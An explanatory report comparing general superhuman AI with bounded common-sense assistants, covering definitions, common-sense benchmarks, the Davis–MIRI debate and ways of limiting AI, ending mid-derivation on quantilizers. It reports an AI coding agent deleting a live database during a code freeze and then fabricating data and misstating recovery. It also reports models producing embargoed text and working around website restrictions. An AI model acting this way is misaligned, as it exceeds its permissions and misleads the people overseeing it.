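# Trade-offs between general superhuman AI and bounded common-sense assistants

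## The two aims and the terms needed to compare them

General superhuman AI, often called superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all kinds of cognitive work. Nobody has built it. A bounded common-sense assistant, a more modest goal, helps a person with tasks that the person sets and can check. It knows enough about everyday things, people and norms to handle situations nobody spelled out, and its developers deliberately limit its abilities, permissions or effects so that they know the worst it can do and can accept it. The two aims differ in what they could deliver, what could go wrong, how far people could keep control, and how likely anyone is to build them.

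The two aims are also the ends of a range. Developers can separately set how broad a system's scope is, how skilled it is, and how free it is to act without asking. Much of the serious argument is about the combinations in between.

### One request, handled twice

Suppose a woman asks an AI system to plan her mother's move into care. Her mother is eighty-four, lives alone, and fell twice last winter.

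A bounded assistant would first ask what the mother wants and who has legal authority over her money. It would then find homes with vacancies, compare their fees and draft an email to the family doctor. Common sense would lead it to warn, without prompting, that nobody should give up the apartment until a home has confirmed a room. It would not send or sign anything. Its comparison of homes might be about as good as one a careful friend could make in a free weekend, and it could miss the best option if that option depended on an obscure part of benefits law.

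A general superhuman system with freedom to act could do the work of a geriatrician, a benefits lawyer and a care manager together, and better than any of them. It might work out from the medical records that a change of medication caused the falls and that the move is unnecessary. Or it might negotiate with five homes at once and arrange everything by evening. The daughter would struggle to check any of this. If the system had misread what the family wanted, say by treating the risk of another fall as the only thing that mattered, she might find out only after the apartment had been given up.

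Those two cases differ in both skill and independence, but the two can vary separately. If the superhuman planner loses its permission to send or sign, it becomes an extraordinarily skilled adviser whose advice is still hard to check. The modest assistant can do real damage with ordinary ability if it has the daughter's passwords and is told to act on its own.

An *assistant* leaves decisions to the person it helps. An *agent* plans and acts over many steps without approval for each one. *Tool AI* gives answers or performs a set function and pursues no goals of its own. *Autonomy* is how independently a system acts, *generality* is how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and *intelligence* is how well it performs them.

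### Where the aims come from

Common sense was a goal of AI research almost from the start. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, proposed a program called the advice taker. A user would tell it facts and wishes in plain statements, and it would deduce what followed. McCarthy considered a program to have common sense if it worked out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. His ultimate objective went beyond modest help to a program that learned from experience as well as people do.

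The assistant tradition developed alongside that work, from the idea that computers should extend human abilities instead of replacing them. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) lists some of its products: Siri and Alexa, software that supports doctors' diagnoses, and automated financial advisers. Most of these improve a narrow kind of decision. But the paper also discusses proposals for a moral adviser that would reason from the user's own values with more information and processing power than any human expert. Such a system would be superhuman in one field but still leave the choice to the user, so the two aims overlap even within the assistant tradition.

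The other line begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this, in a passage that *Technological Singularity* reproduces, as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and writers now call the process recursive self-improvement. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is still the center of the argument. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would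 arrive in the twentieth century, but this forecast failed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Such an intellect could run on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify, because they are not intellects and they perform much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

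Artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls between the two aims and here means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The book's definition required "autonomous self-control", but many later definitions dropped that requirement. This matters because a system can be general without being autonomous.

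### From trained model to assistant to agent

Developers build current general models in stages. They first train a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and in doing so the network picks up facts, grammar and some patterns of reasoning. They then train it on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or other models, so that it responds helpfully to requests. In a further stage, they reward the model for results a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a wider pattern in which developers use ever more data and computing power to steadily improve performance, and AI systems increasingly help to train other AI systems.

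A trained model by itself only produces output. To make an agent, developers wrap it in software that gives it tools and permissions. The model writes a request, such as to search a website or send an email. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next request. This loop runs until the task is done or something stops it. The model that helps with the mother's move is an assistant when used in a chat window, but it becomes an agent, without any retraining, if someone connects it to the daughter's email and bank account and lets the loop run without approvals.

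Burnell and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the whole system, since testing the model alone would not show how the deployed product behaves. They concede that, awkwardly, a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Where AI stands and what the laboratories want

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the leading laboratories' code. The models' performance is much less consistent outside fields where a computer can check the answer, and none of them meets Bostrom's definition. Whether any of them counts as AGI is disputed,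 and Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived.

OpenAI's stated aims cover both ends of the range. In October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "personal AGI" that would help people at work and in daily life. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a research plan that ran from a system with the abilities of a research intern, due by September 2026, to a fully autonomous AI researcher. In the spring of 2026, Altman published a set of principles, and Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* quotes the passage on power. It describes two futures with superintelligence, one in which a few companies control it and another, which Altman preferred, in which people hold power in a decentralized way.

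Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, then compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that their priorities include an automated AI researcher and a faster economy, and that they deny wanting to automate everything. The plan also promises a personal AGI for everyone, so it commits the company to both a widely available assistant and the kind of machine researcher that Good's argument starts from. The personal AGI would serve as an assistant, but the term doesn't suggest any limit on its ability.

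Anthropic's position is similar, on one reading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical summary of the long legal document the company filed to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. At Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues name both universal assistants and powerful scientific tools as uses of a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Microsoft has announced a "humanist superintelligence", meaning superhuman ability within set limits. The laboratories seem to treat the assistant mostly as the product and general superhuman ability as the direction of research.

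### Performance and generality

Statements like these are hard to compare because speakers mean different things by "AGI". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers the most widely used remedy, a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

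| Performance level | Standard | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | 2023 chatbots such as ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Late-2026 frontier model |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | |
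| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | Superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues made all of these placements except the late-2026 model's, which is a judgment explained below. Stockfish is a chess program that no human can beat. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. Both belong in the bottom left cell, domain-specific superhuman AI, and neither can help plan a move into care. The 2023 chatbot could at least attempt that task and thousands of others. It wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but was only Emerging at most tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall. They regard the Competent level in the right-hand column as the best match for many earlier ideas of AGI.

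A late-2026 frontier model is hard to place in this scheme. In mathematics it has done what no human had managed, which puts it on the bottom row for that subject. But its overall rating depends on the minimum level it reaches across *most* cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues do not define "most". An uneven model might be Superhuman on 20 percent of tasks, Expert on another 40, Competent on another 25, and Emerging on the last 15. If "most" means more than half, this model is an Expert AGI. At 80 percent it is Competent, and at 90 percent it is only Emerging, the same level as the chatbot of 2023. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but less than 100 percent. Competent is probably the fairest rating for today's best models, though a strict reader could rate them lower without misjudging what they can do.

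The choice of human comparison group also matters. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the grid, would use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Outscoring that sample at mathematics is much easier than outscoring mathematicians. They would also plot the system's percentile separately on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, which would show the unevenness that a single rating hides.

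Other critics question the generality axis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the grid as a way to support more nuanced discussion. But they also object, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, that it treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. The objection is relevant here because an assistant that handles everything about elder care and nothing else fits neither column well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making generality explicit and grading autonomy separately, but objects that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that these decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

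Even so, the grid is useful for sorting rival definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place near the Exceptional row. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems from 0 to 100 percent against that standard. A definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which counts as superintelligence on the grid. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether AGI is here even if they agree on all the facts about a model.

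Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not require anyone to use them, so a developer could build an AGI and deploy it only as a consultant. Their example of the top level is an autonomous personal assistant, which is an agent in this report's terms, even if its developer calls it an assistant.

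### One quantity or many

The grid assumes that performance on very different tasks can be combined into a meaningful overall measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces a good deal of disagreement in the field to that assumption. In the paper's terms, realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists hold that it is a collection of distinct abilities, each tied to a setting, with no common scale.

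The clearest realist statement is a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is an agent, E is the set of all environments under consideration, V is how well the agent achieves its goals in environment μ, and w is the weight given to that environment. The agent's intelligence is the weighted sum of V over all environments in E. Pluralists reject adding up performance across environments. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have traveled, which works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where animals do better by using landmarks. Realists reply that both methods solve one problem, planning a path under uncertainty, while pluralists answer that this "one problem" exists only in the mind of the person describing it.

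Realists and pluralists interpret the same evidence about AI differently. When larger models improve smoothly on many tests, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see models becoming better fitted to the tests people chose to write. When an ability such as arithmetic appears suddenly at a certain model size, realists see a real jump, while pluralists suspect that scoring with a pass mark has made gradual improvement look abrupt. If a model plans badly, realists look for a missing component and pluralists look for a basic mismatch with human thinking. Oldenburg and colleagues associate realism with worry about a superintelligent agent, and pluralism with worry about many separate harms that each need their own remedy.

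Realists and pluralists can both cite a model that proves famous theorems but makes mistakes in everyday judgment. Realists see its mathematical ability as a sign that similar ability will follow in other fields. Pluralists can reply that mathematics offers unlimited practice with automatic checking, which caring for an elderly parent does not. More scores on mathematics and everyday judgment will not settle the disagreement. A better test would measure how much, if at all, training in one field improves performance in distant fields that the training left out.

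Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge an internal problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. They also allow for mixed positions. For example, someone can believe in a single underlying capacity but test field by field because no universal measure is practical yet.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object to generality on different grounds in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun co-wrote. They argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is excellent at chess compared with other humans but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. Since resources are finite, they argue, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks should outperform one that tries to do them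 all. They therefore want the field to pursue superhuman skill in particular areas and speed in learning new ones. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory.

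They are right about that, but their conclusion is less secure. Finite resources prevent any system from being best at everything, but they do not rule out one that beats humans at nearly everything humans do, which is all Bostrom's definition requires. The dispute does matter for systems that fall between the two aims. If skill in one field comes largely from a shared capacity, a system that is superhuman in medicine and incompetent elsewhere will be hard to build and may need deliberate restrictions to stay that way. If abilities are mostly separate, development will naturally produce such systems. In either case, a narrow system is not necessarily safe. Morris and colleagues warn that a system that gained strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

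### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Vallor argues that calling such a system superhuman reduces "human" to the part of us that completes tasks, and makes it easier to undervalue human agency. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable systems in critical infrastructure are dangerous and need better governance, but argues that nobody needs the word "superhuman" to make that case.

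The term "superhuman" has arguably only ever referred to performance. Bostrom deliberately left consciousness open, and Morris and colleagues define their levels by what a system can do, regardless of its internal workings. This meaning makes "superhuman" a usable technical term, and it is enough for questions about risk, because a machine that outperforms every human strategist is hard to control whether or not it feels anything.

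It works less well for questions about benefit. Bostrom's list includes general wisdom and social skills, and it is unclear what the 99th percentile of wisdom would be or who would judge it. The daughter needs a list of homes with vacancies, but she also needs a conversation in which her mother can say what she is afraid of losing. A system could score highest in every row of the grid without that conversation taking place.

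## What common sense is, and whether it makes an AI safe

The assistant that warned the daughter not to give up her mother's apartment too early was using common sense. Common sense includes at least four abilities, and a system can be good at some and poor at others.

*Physical knowledge* is knowing how objects, space and time work. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked AI models whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too.

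*Social knowledge* is knowing how people feel, behave and judge each other. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) discusses an item in which Bob paid for Charlie's college education, and Charlie now acts as if this never happened. "He" is Bob if the next sentence is "He is very hurt", but Charlie if it is "He is very ungrateful". Kocijan and colleagues note that the item might not work so well in a culture where college is nearly free.

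The third ability is *understanding what a request leaves unsaid*. In a scenario from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a user tells an agent to "delete old documents to free up space". A sensible person would spare current projects and files with no backup. An agent that deleted the largest old files would follow the instruction but might destroy years of work.

The fourth is *judgment about when to stop and ask*. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) asked agents to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database that doesn't define "quick". An agent can't infer the user's cutoff from general knowledge, so it has to ask.

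### How a Winograd schema works, and why the test fell

For most of the 2010s, the best-known test of machine common sense was the Winograd schema, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

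The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and offers two answers. A shortcut such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong, so on average it does no better than guessing. People score about 95 percent. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks that rule, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

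In a 2016 competition, six programs tried 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best scored 58 percent. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 percent. Both were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar sentences.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common sense. Good schemas were hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Even then, 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired, and text about repairs mentions roofs far more often than trees. Other researchers attributed high scores to lenient scoring and answers that had leaked into the training text, and scores dropped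 significantly when they corrected for these problems. In a 2011 email to Davis, Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that clever engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

The first replacements had similar problems. WinoGrande, a much larger collection written by paid online workers, often broke Levesque's rules. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, but *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work showing that models often choose the same answer even when given irrelevant text. Models also now reach the top of the scale within months on tests meant to stay hard for years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

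Some researchers have since turned to trick questions that people find easy, such as Tang's 100 questions and the 213 in SimpleBench. Others put agents in simulated workplaces or on simulated phones and watch what they do. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to go ahead in one and wrong in the other.

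### What the 2025 and 2026 scores show

| Source | Ability tested | Best score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | Physical and social knowledge, trick wording | 86.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Nine people averaged 83.7% |
| Tang | Physical and social knowledge, trick wording | 80.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | No formal human score |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | What a request leaves unsaid | 48.3% (GPT-5.2-pro) | No human score |
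| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks | When to ask | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 90.7% for the same model with nothing missing |
| Liu and colleagues | When to hold back | 59.5% of pairs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | At most 25% by acting at random |

Scores on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, have risen fast. OpenAI's o1-preview once scored 41.7 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 76.4 percent. Two models score above the human average on the September 2026 leaderboard, which the browser company Tabbit copied in its *SimpleBench* (2026). But that average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, more than the models' lead. The standard prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces, also tells the model to pick "the most realistic answer", a hint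 that few users would think to give. The best models are probably about as good as ordinary people at written puzzles of this kind.

They are less consistent than that suggests. Tang asked every question ten times, and the best model answered only 74 of the 100 correctly every time. Letting models reason for longer raised scores by about three points overall, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by twenty points on questions that depend on exactly what a phrase covers. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length are nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic and much worse where the two differ. A standard example of such a difference is that someone who hears "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you ten dollars" assumes that not mowing means no money, though this doesn't logically follow. These results slightly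 favor the pluralists, since skill at formal problems has only partly carried over to everyday reasoning.

The agent tests produce lower scores, partly by design. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter threw out every scenario that all their trial models passed, and they counted a scenario as passed only if the agent met every requirement. The best model passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios but met 72.7 percent of the requirements on average. Its pass rate doesn't mean that it would fail half of ordinary requests. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, as a careful person often would have.

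Trinh and colleagues compared each model with itself, so their results are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine in ten of the database tasks when it had all the information, but fewer than four in ten when it had to notice a gap and ask a simulated colleague. GPT models rarely asked, and Gemini's questions were often too broad to get a useful reply. Scale AI, where the test was developed, reports that in 45 percent of one class of Claude's failures, the model recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

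Liu and colleagues found a similar gap across 17 models. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they should refuse or ask. A model that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to succeed on the paired task where it should refuse or ask. The models also weren't reliably more careful when a mistake would change something in the simulated world than when it would only make a report wrong.

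All of these agent results come from models that developers have since replaced, so current models may well score higher. The skill can also be taught. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking precise, necessary questions, and it improved both at asking and at finishing tasks, including in a field not covered by that training. But the evidence undercuts the hope that models will develop judgment about when to stop simply by getting better at everything else.

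### Whether common sense requires generality

One argument against the possibility of a bounded common-sense assistant is that everyday situations can require knowledge from any field. A system that can draw on any field is general, so an assistant with common sense would already be a general AI.

The first premise is mostly right. The mother's move involves medicine, property law, family history and whether her wardrobe will fit through a door, and nobody could list in advance all the fields that might come up. But the depth required is modest. The assistant needs to know that a new medicine can make an old person dizzy and that a doctor should look into it, without having to work out the right dose. Some of what it needs to know, such as which home the mother liked when she visited, belongs to no field.

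The second premise is true only if "general" means having broad knowledge. A system with broad knowledge doesn't necessarily perform a broad range of tasks, perform them better than people, or act without approval. Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposes building advanced AI as a set of separate services, argues that broad knowledge can support narrow tasks. For example, a translator may need to know about cooking, contracts or the rules of cricket to get a sentence right, but the job is still to turn one text into another.

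So common sense requires breadth, but not superhuman skill or much independence. A less independent system even needs less common sense, because a daughter who approves each step supplies some of the judgment herself. Approving each step takes her time, though, and she can only catch the problems she notices.

The argument does raise a practical difficulty, because developers currently give an assistant broad knowledge by training a general model, which can then attempt thousands of tasks besides the one they want. The assistant's narrowness comes from later training, instructions and permissions, which someone can change.

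### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Even perfect common sense would not determine what a system does with it. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, began the clearest exchange on this point with *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The book warns that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. Davis doubted that great intelligence brings unlimited power, and he disagreed with Bostrom's view that giving a machine ethics would be especially hard.

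Davis argued that an AI has to understand ordinary morality to follow stories or deal with people. Bostrom's imagined machine is a master manipulator, and a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage. Davis concluded that any system as capable as Bostrom feared would understand human morality, and he could not see what technical difficulty remained in getting the system to follow it.

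Davis suggested a way to stop an AI from killing or enslaving everyone. Its developers choose a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions, and whose biographies it has read. They then tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis offered this only as a minimum standard. He thought people would be safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own.

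The rule has gaps. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post from the time, points out that somebody has to choose the people, combine their verdicts and guess what they would have thought of technologies they never saw. It also warns that working out those verdicts may be harder for an AI than something like taking over the economy, in which case the AI would become dangerous before it could apply the safeguard.

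The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (February 2015) that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. MIRI's example was an AI whose developers tell it to do what Gandhi would want. If they write this into the system before it is intelligent, they must define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and they will probably get it wrong. If they wait until the system is intelligent enough to work out what they mean, they need some earlier reason to trust its answer. MIRI added that developers can easily see whether a vision program is improving, while people disagree about ethics, and a machine that fails at ethics is not necessarily less powerful.

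Language models have since removed part of MIRI's difficulty. Instead of defining Gandhi in code, a developer can type Davis's rule in plain English, and a current model will apply it sensibly to most cases. Davis seems to have been right that understanding ordinary morality was one of the easier problems. But a model must also be trained to follow the rule, and that training has proved unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that in 74 percent of the cases where the agents they tested failed to stop partway through a task, the agents had already received the information that should have stopped them. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a text as confidential and embargoed, and then produced the text. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

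This doesn't prove that the models have goals that differ from their developers'. They may just fail to apply a warning to their next action. Either way, the user's flight is canceled, but the difference matters for general superhuman AI. Lapses of attention should become rarer as systems improve, but a system that understands a rule and isn't motivated to follow it would only get better at appearing to obey. The social knowledge that Davis counted on would help it do so.

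Safety may require only a fairly modest motive. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI need not want the same long-term future as people, or have humanlike values at all, as long as it reliably rejects opportunities to go rogue. This requirement is similar in form to Davis's rule, since both forbid actions instead of setting a goal. It is less demanding than making a machine good, but developers would still have to instill the motive and check that it holds.

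### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent also had clear instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. It deleted the company's live database anyway. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident record with an AI-written summary, reports that the agent then fabricated data to cover up the error.

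That record describes the loss as permanent, but Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand after the agent told him that restoring it would not work.

Physical knowledge was irrelevant here. The agent doesn't seem to have lacked social knowledge either, since it described the seriousness of what it had done in terms any manager would recognize. A grasp of the unsaid would have helped if Lemkin had only hinted that the data mattered, but he had stated the rule outright. The fourth ability, judgment about when to stop and ask, did fail, but even that may not explain the deletion, because the instructions had already settled the question. The agent only needed to follow them, so the case looks more like MIRI's gap between understanding and acting than like a shortage of common sense. The false statement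 about recovery was a separate failure of accuracy or honesty, which none of the four abilities covers.

The agent's own explanation doesn't help much. It called the episode a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

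Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In response, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the code. With separate databases, an agent that makes the same mistake during development destroys a working copy, not the customers' data.

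## What it means for an AI to be bounded

Replit separated its databases, which limited what its agent could damage through poor judgment but did not improve that judgment. Other bounds on AI work the same way. Developers can put them in several places, but each choice leaves some failures uncovered.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) sorts AI systems with a diagram of three overlapping circles for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reserves the term AGI for systems that match or exceed the most capable humans on all three, a stricter definition than most. He mainly proposes that governments keep developers out of the area where all three circles overlap. In 2026, a group of more than 100 experts convened by Singapore adopted the diagram in a statement of research priorities for AI safety.

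The chapter "Engineering the future" in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives examples of systems that are strong in only one of three properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, is highly capable. Aguirre considers such systems the least troublesome and expects systems with two of the properties to require major efforts to manage.

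A limit on autonomy, such as a rule that a person must approve each action, prevents surprise payments and deleted folders, but not harm caused when a person uses what the AI produces. Suppose an office manager asks an AI for a script that reminds customers about late invoices. The AI only writes the script, but when the manager runs it, it emails every customer once an hour all weekend.

Limiting an AI system's generality prevents harms that require abilities the system lacks. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein structures and can't persuade people. But a narrow system can still be dangerous within its own field. A system that designs medicines by penalizing toxicity can design poisons if a user changes its scoring to reward toxicity.

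Limiting an AI's intelligence rules out plans too clever for anyone to anticipate, but many copies of a limited model can still cause widespread harm. A fraudster needs only passable prose to cheat pensioners, and copies of a mediocre model can write to a million of them. *Keep the Future Human* includes scams and phishing among the risks likely to remain even if nobody builds AGI.

When a system acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work to that standard, but most limits on current AI don't meet it. A developer can list an agent's permissions but usually can't say how likely the agent is to find a way around them.

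### Tasks, resources and effects

Developers can also limit the job itself. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz summarizes Drexler's AI services as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. This rules out open-ended projects, in which a system might gather money or computers because they could be useful later. A translation system that stops at the end of a document has little use for either. The limit doesn't prevent damage that takes little time and few resources, such as deleting a database. It is also less effective if the system saves notes from one short job for the next, since a year of daily jobs can then add up to a single long project.

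Aguirre would cap the computation that developers across the industry may use to train a model and to run it, and would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Such caps would rule out the largest systems. But if researchers learn to get more ability from the same computation, a cap that works today will be too loose later.

A limit on effects restricts what changes in the world, regardless of who approved the action. Limits such as spending caps and backups rule out losses above a known size, but only for the kinds of loss that someone thought to measure. For example, an assistant that can't spend or delete anything can still put a confidential figure in an email.

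Attainable utility preservation is one attempt at a more general definition of a side effect. It penalizes an agent for any action that changes how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Smashing a vase and taking over a bank both change what the agent could do next, so it is penalized for either without its designers having to list them. However, because the penalty depends on the agent's own options, the agent may not be penalized for an action that hurts a bystander but leaves those options unchanged.

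### Quantilizers

Finally, designers can limit an AI system's search for a good action. AI systems often choose actions using a score that approximates what people want but inevitably leaves something out. The harder a system searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well only because of what the score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and circled endlessly to hit the same boost, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

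In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a system designed to search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes how it works. The designers start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The system ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

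Suppose a careful manager is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 ways to cut an office's costs, and the one that saves the most is canceling the fire alarm contract. The manager would cancel it one time in 1,000, while a system that maximizes savings would always cancel it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten plans that save the most, so it would cancel the contract one time in ten.

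To get the general result, let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Leaving aside an action that falls exactly on the cutoff,

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by q makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again. An action on the cutoff gets only part of its share, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c(a) is zero or more. The expected harm is

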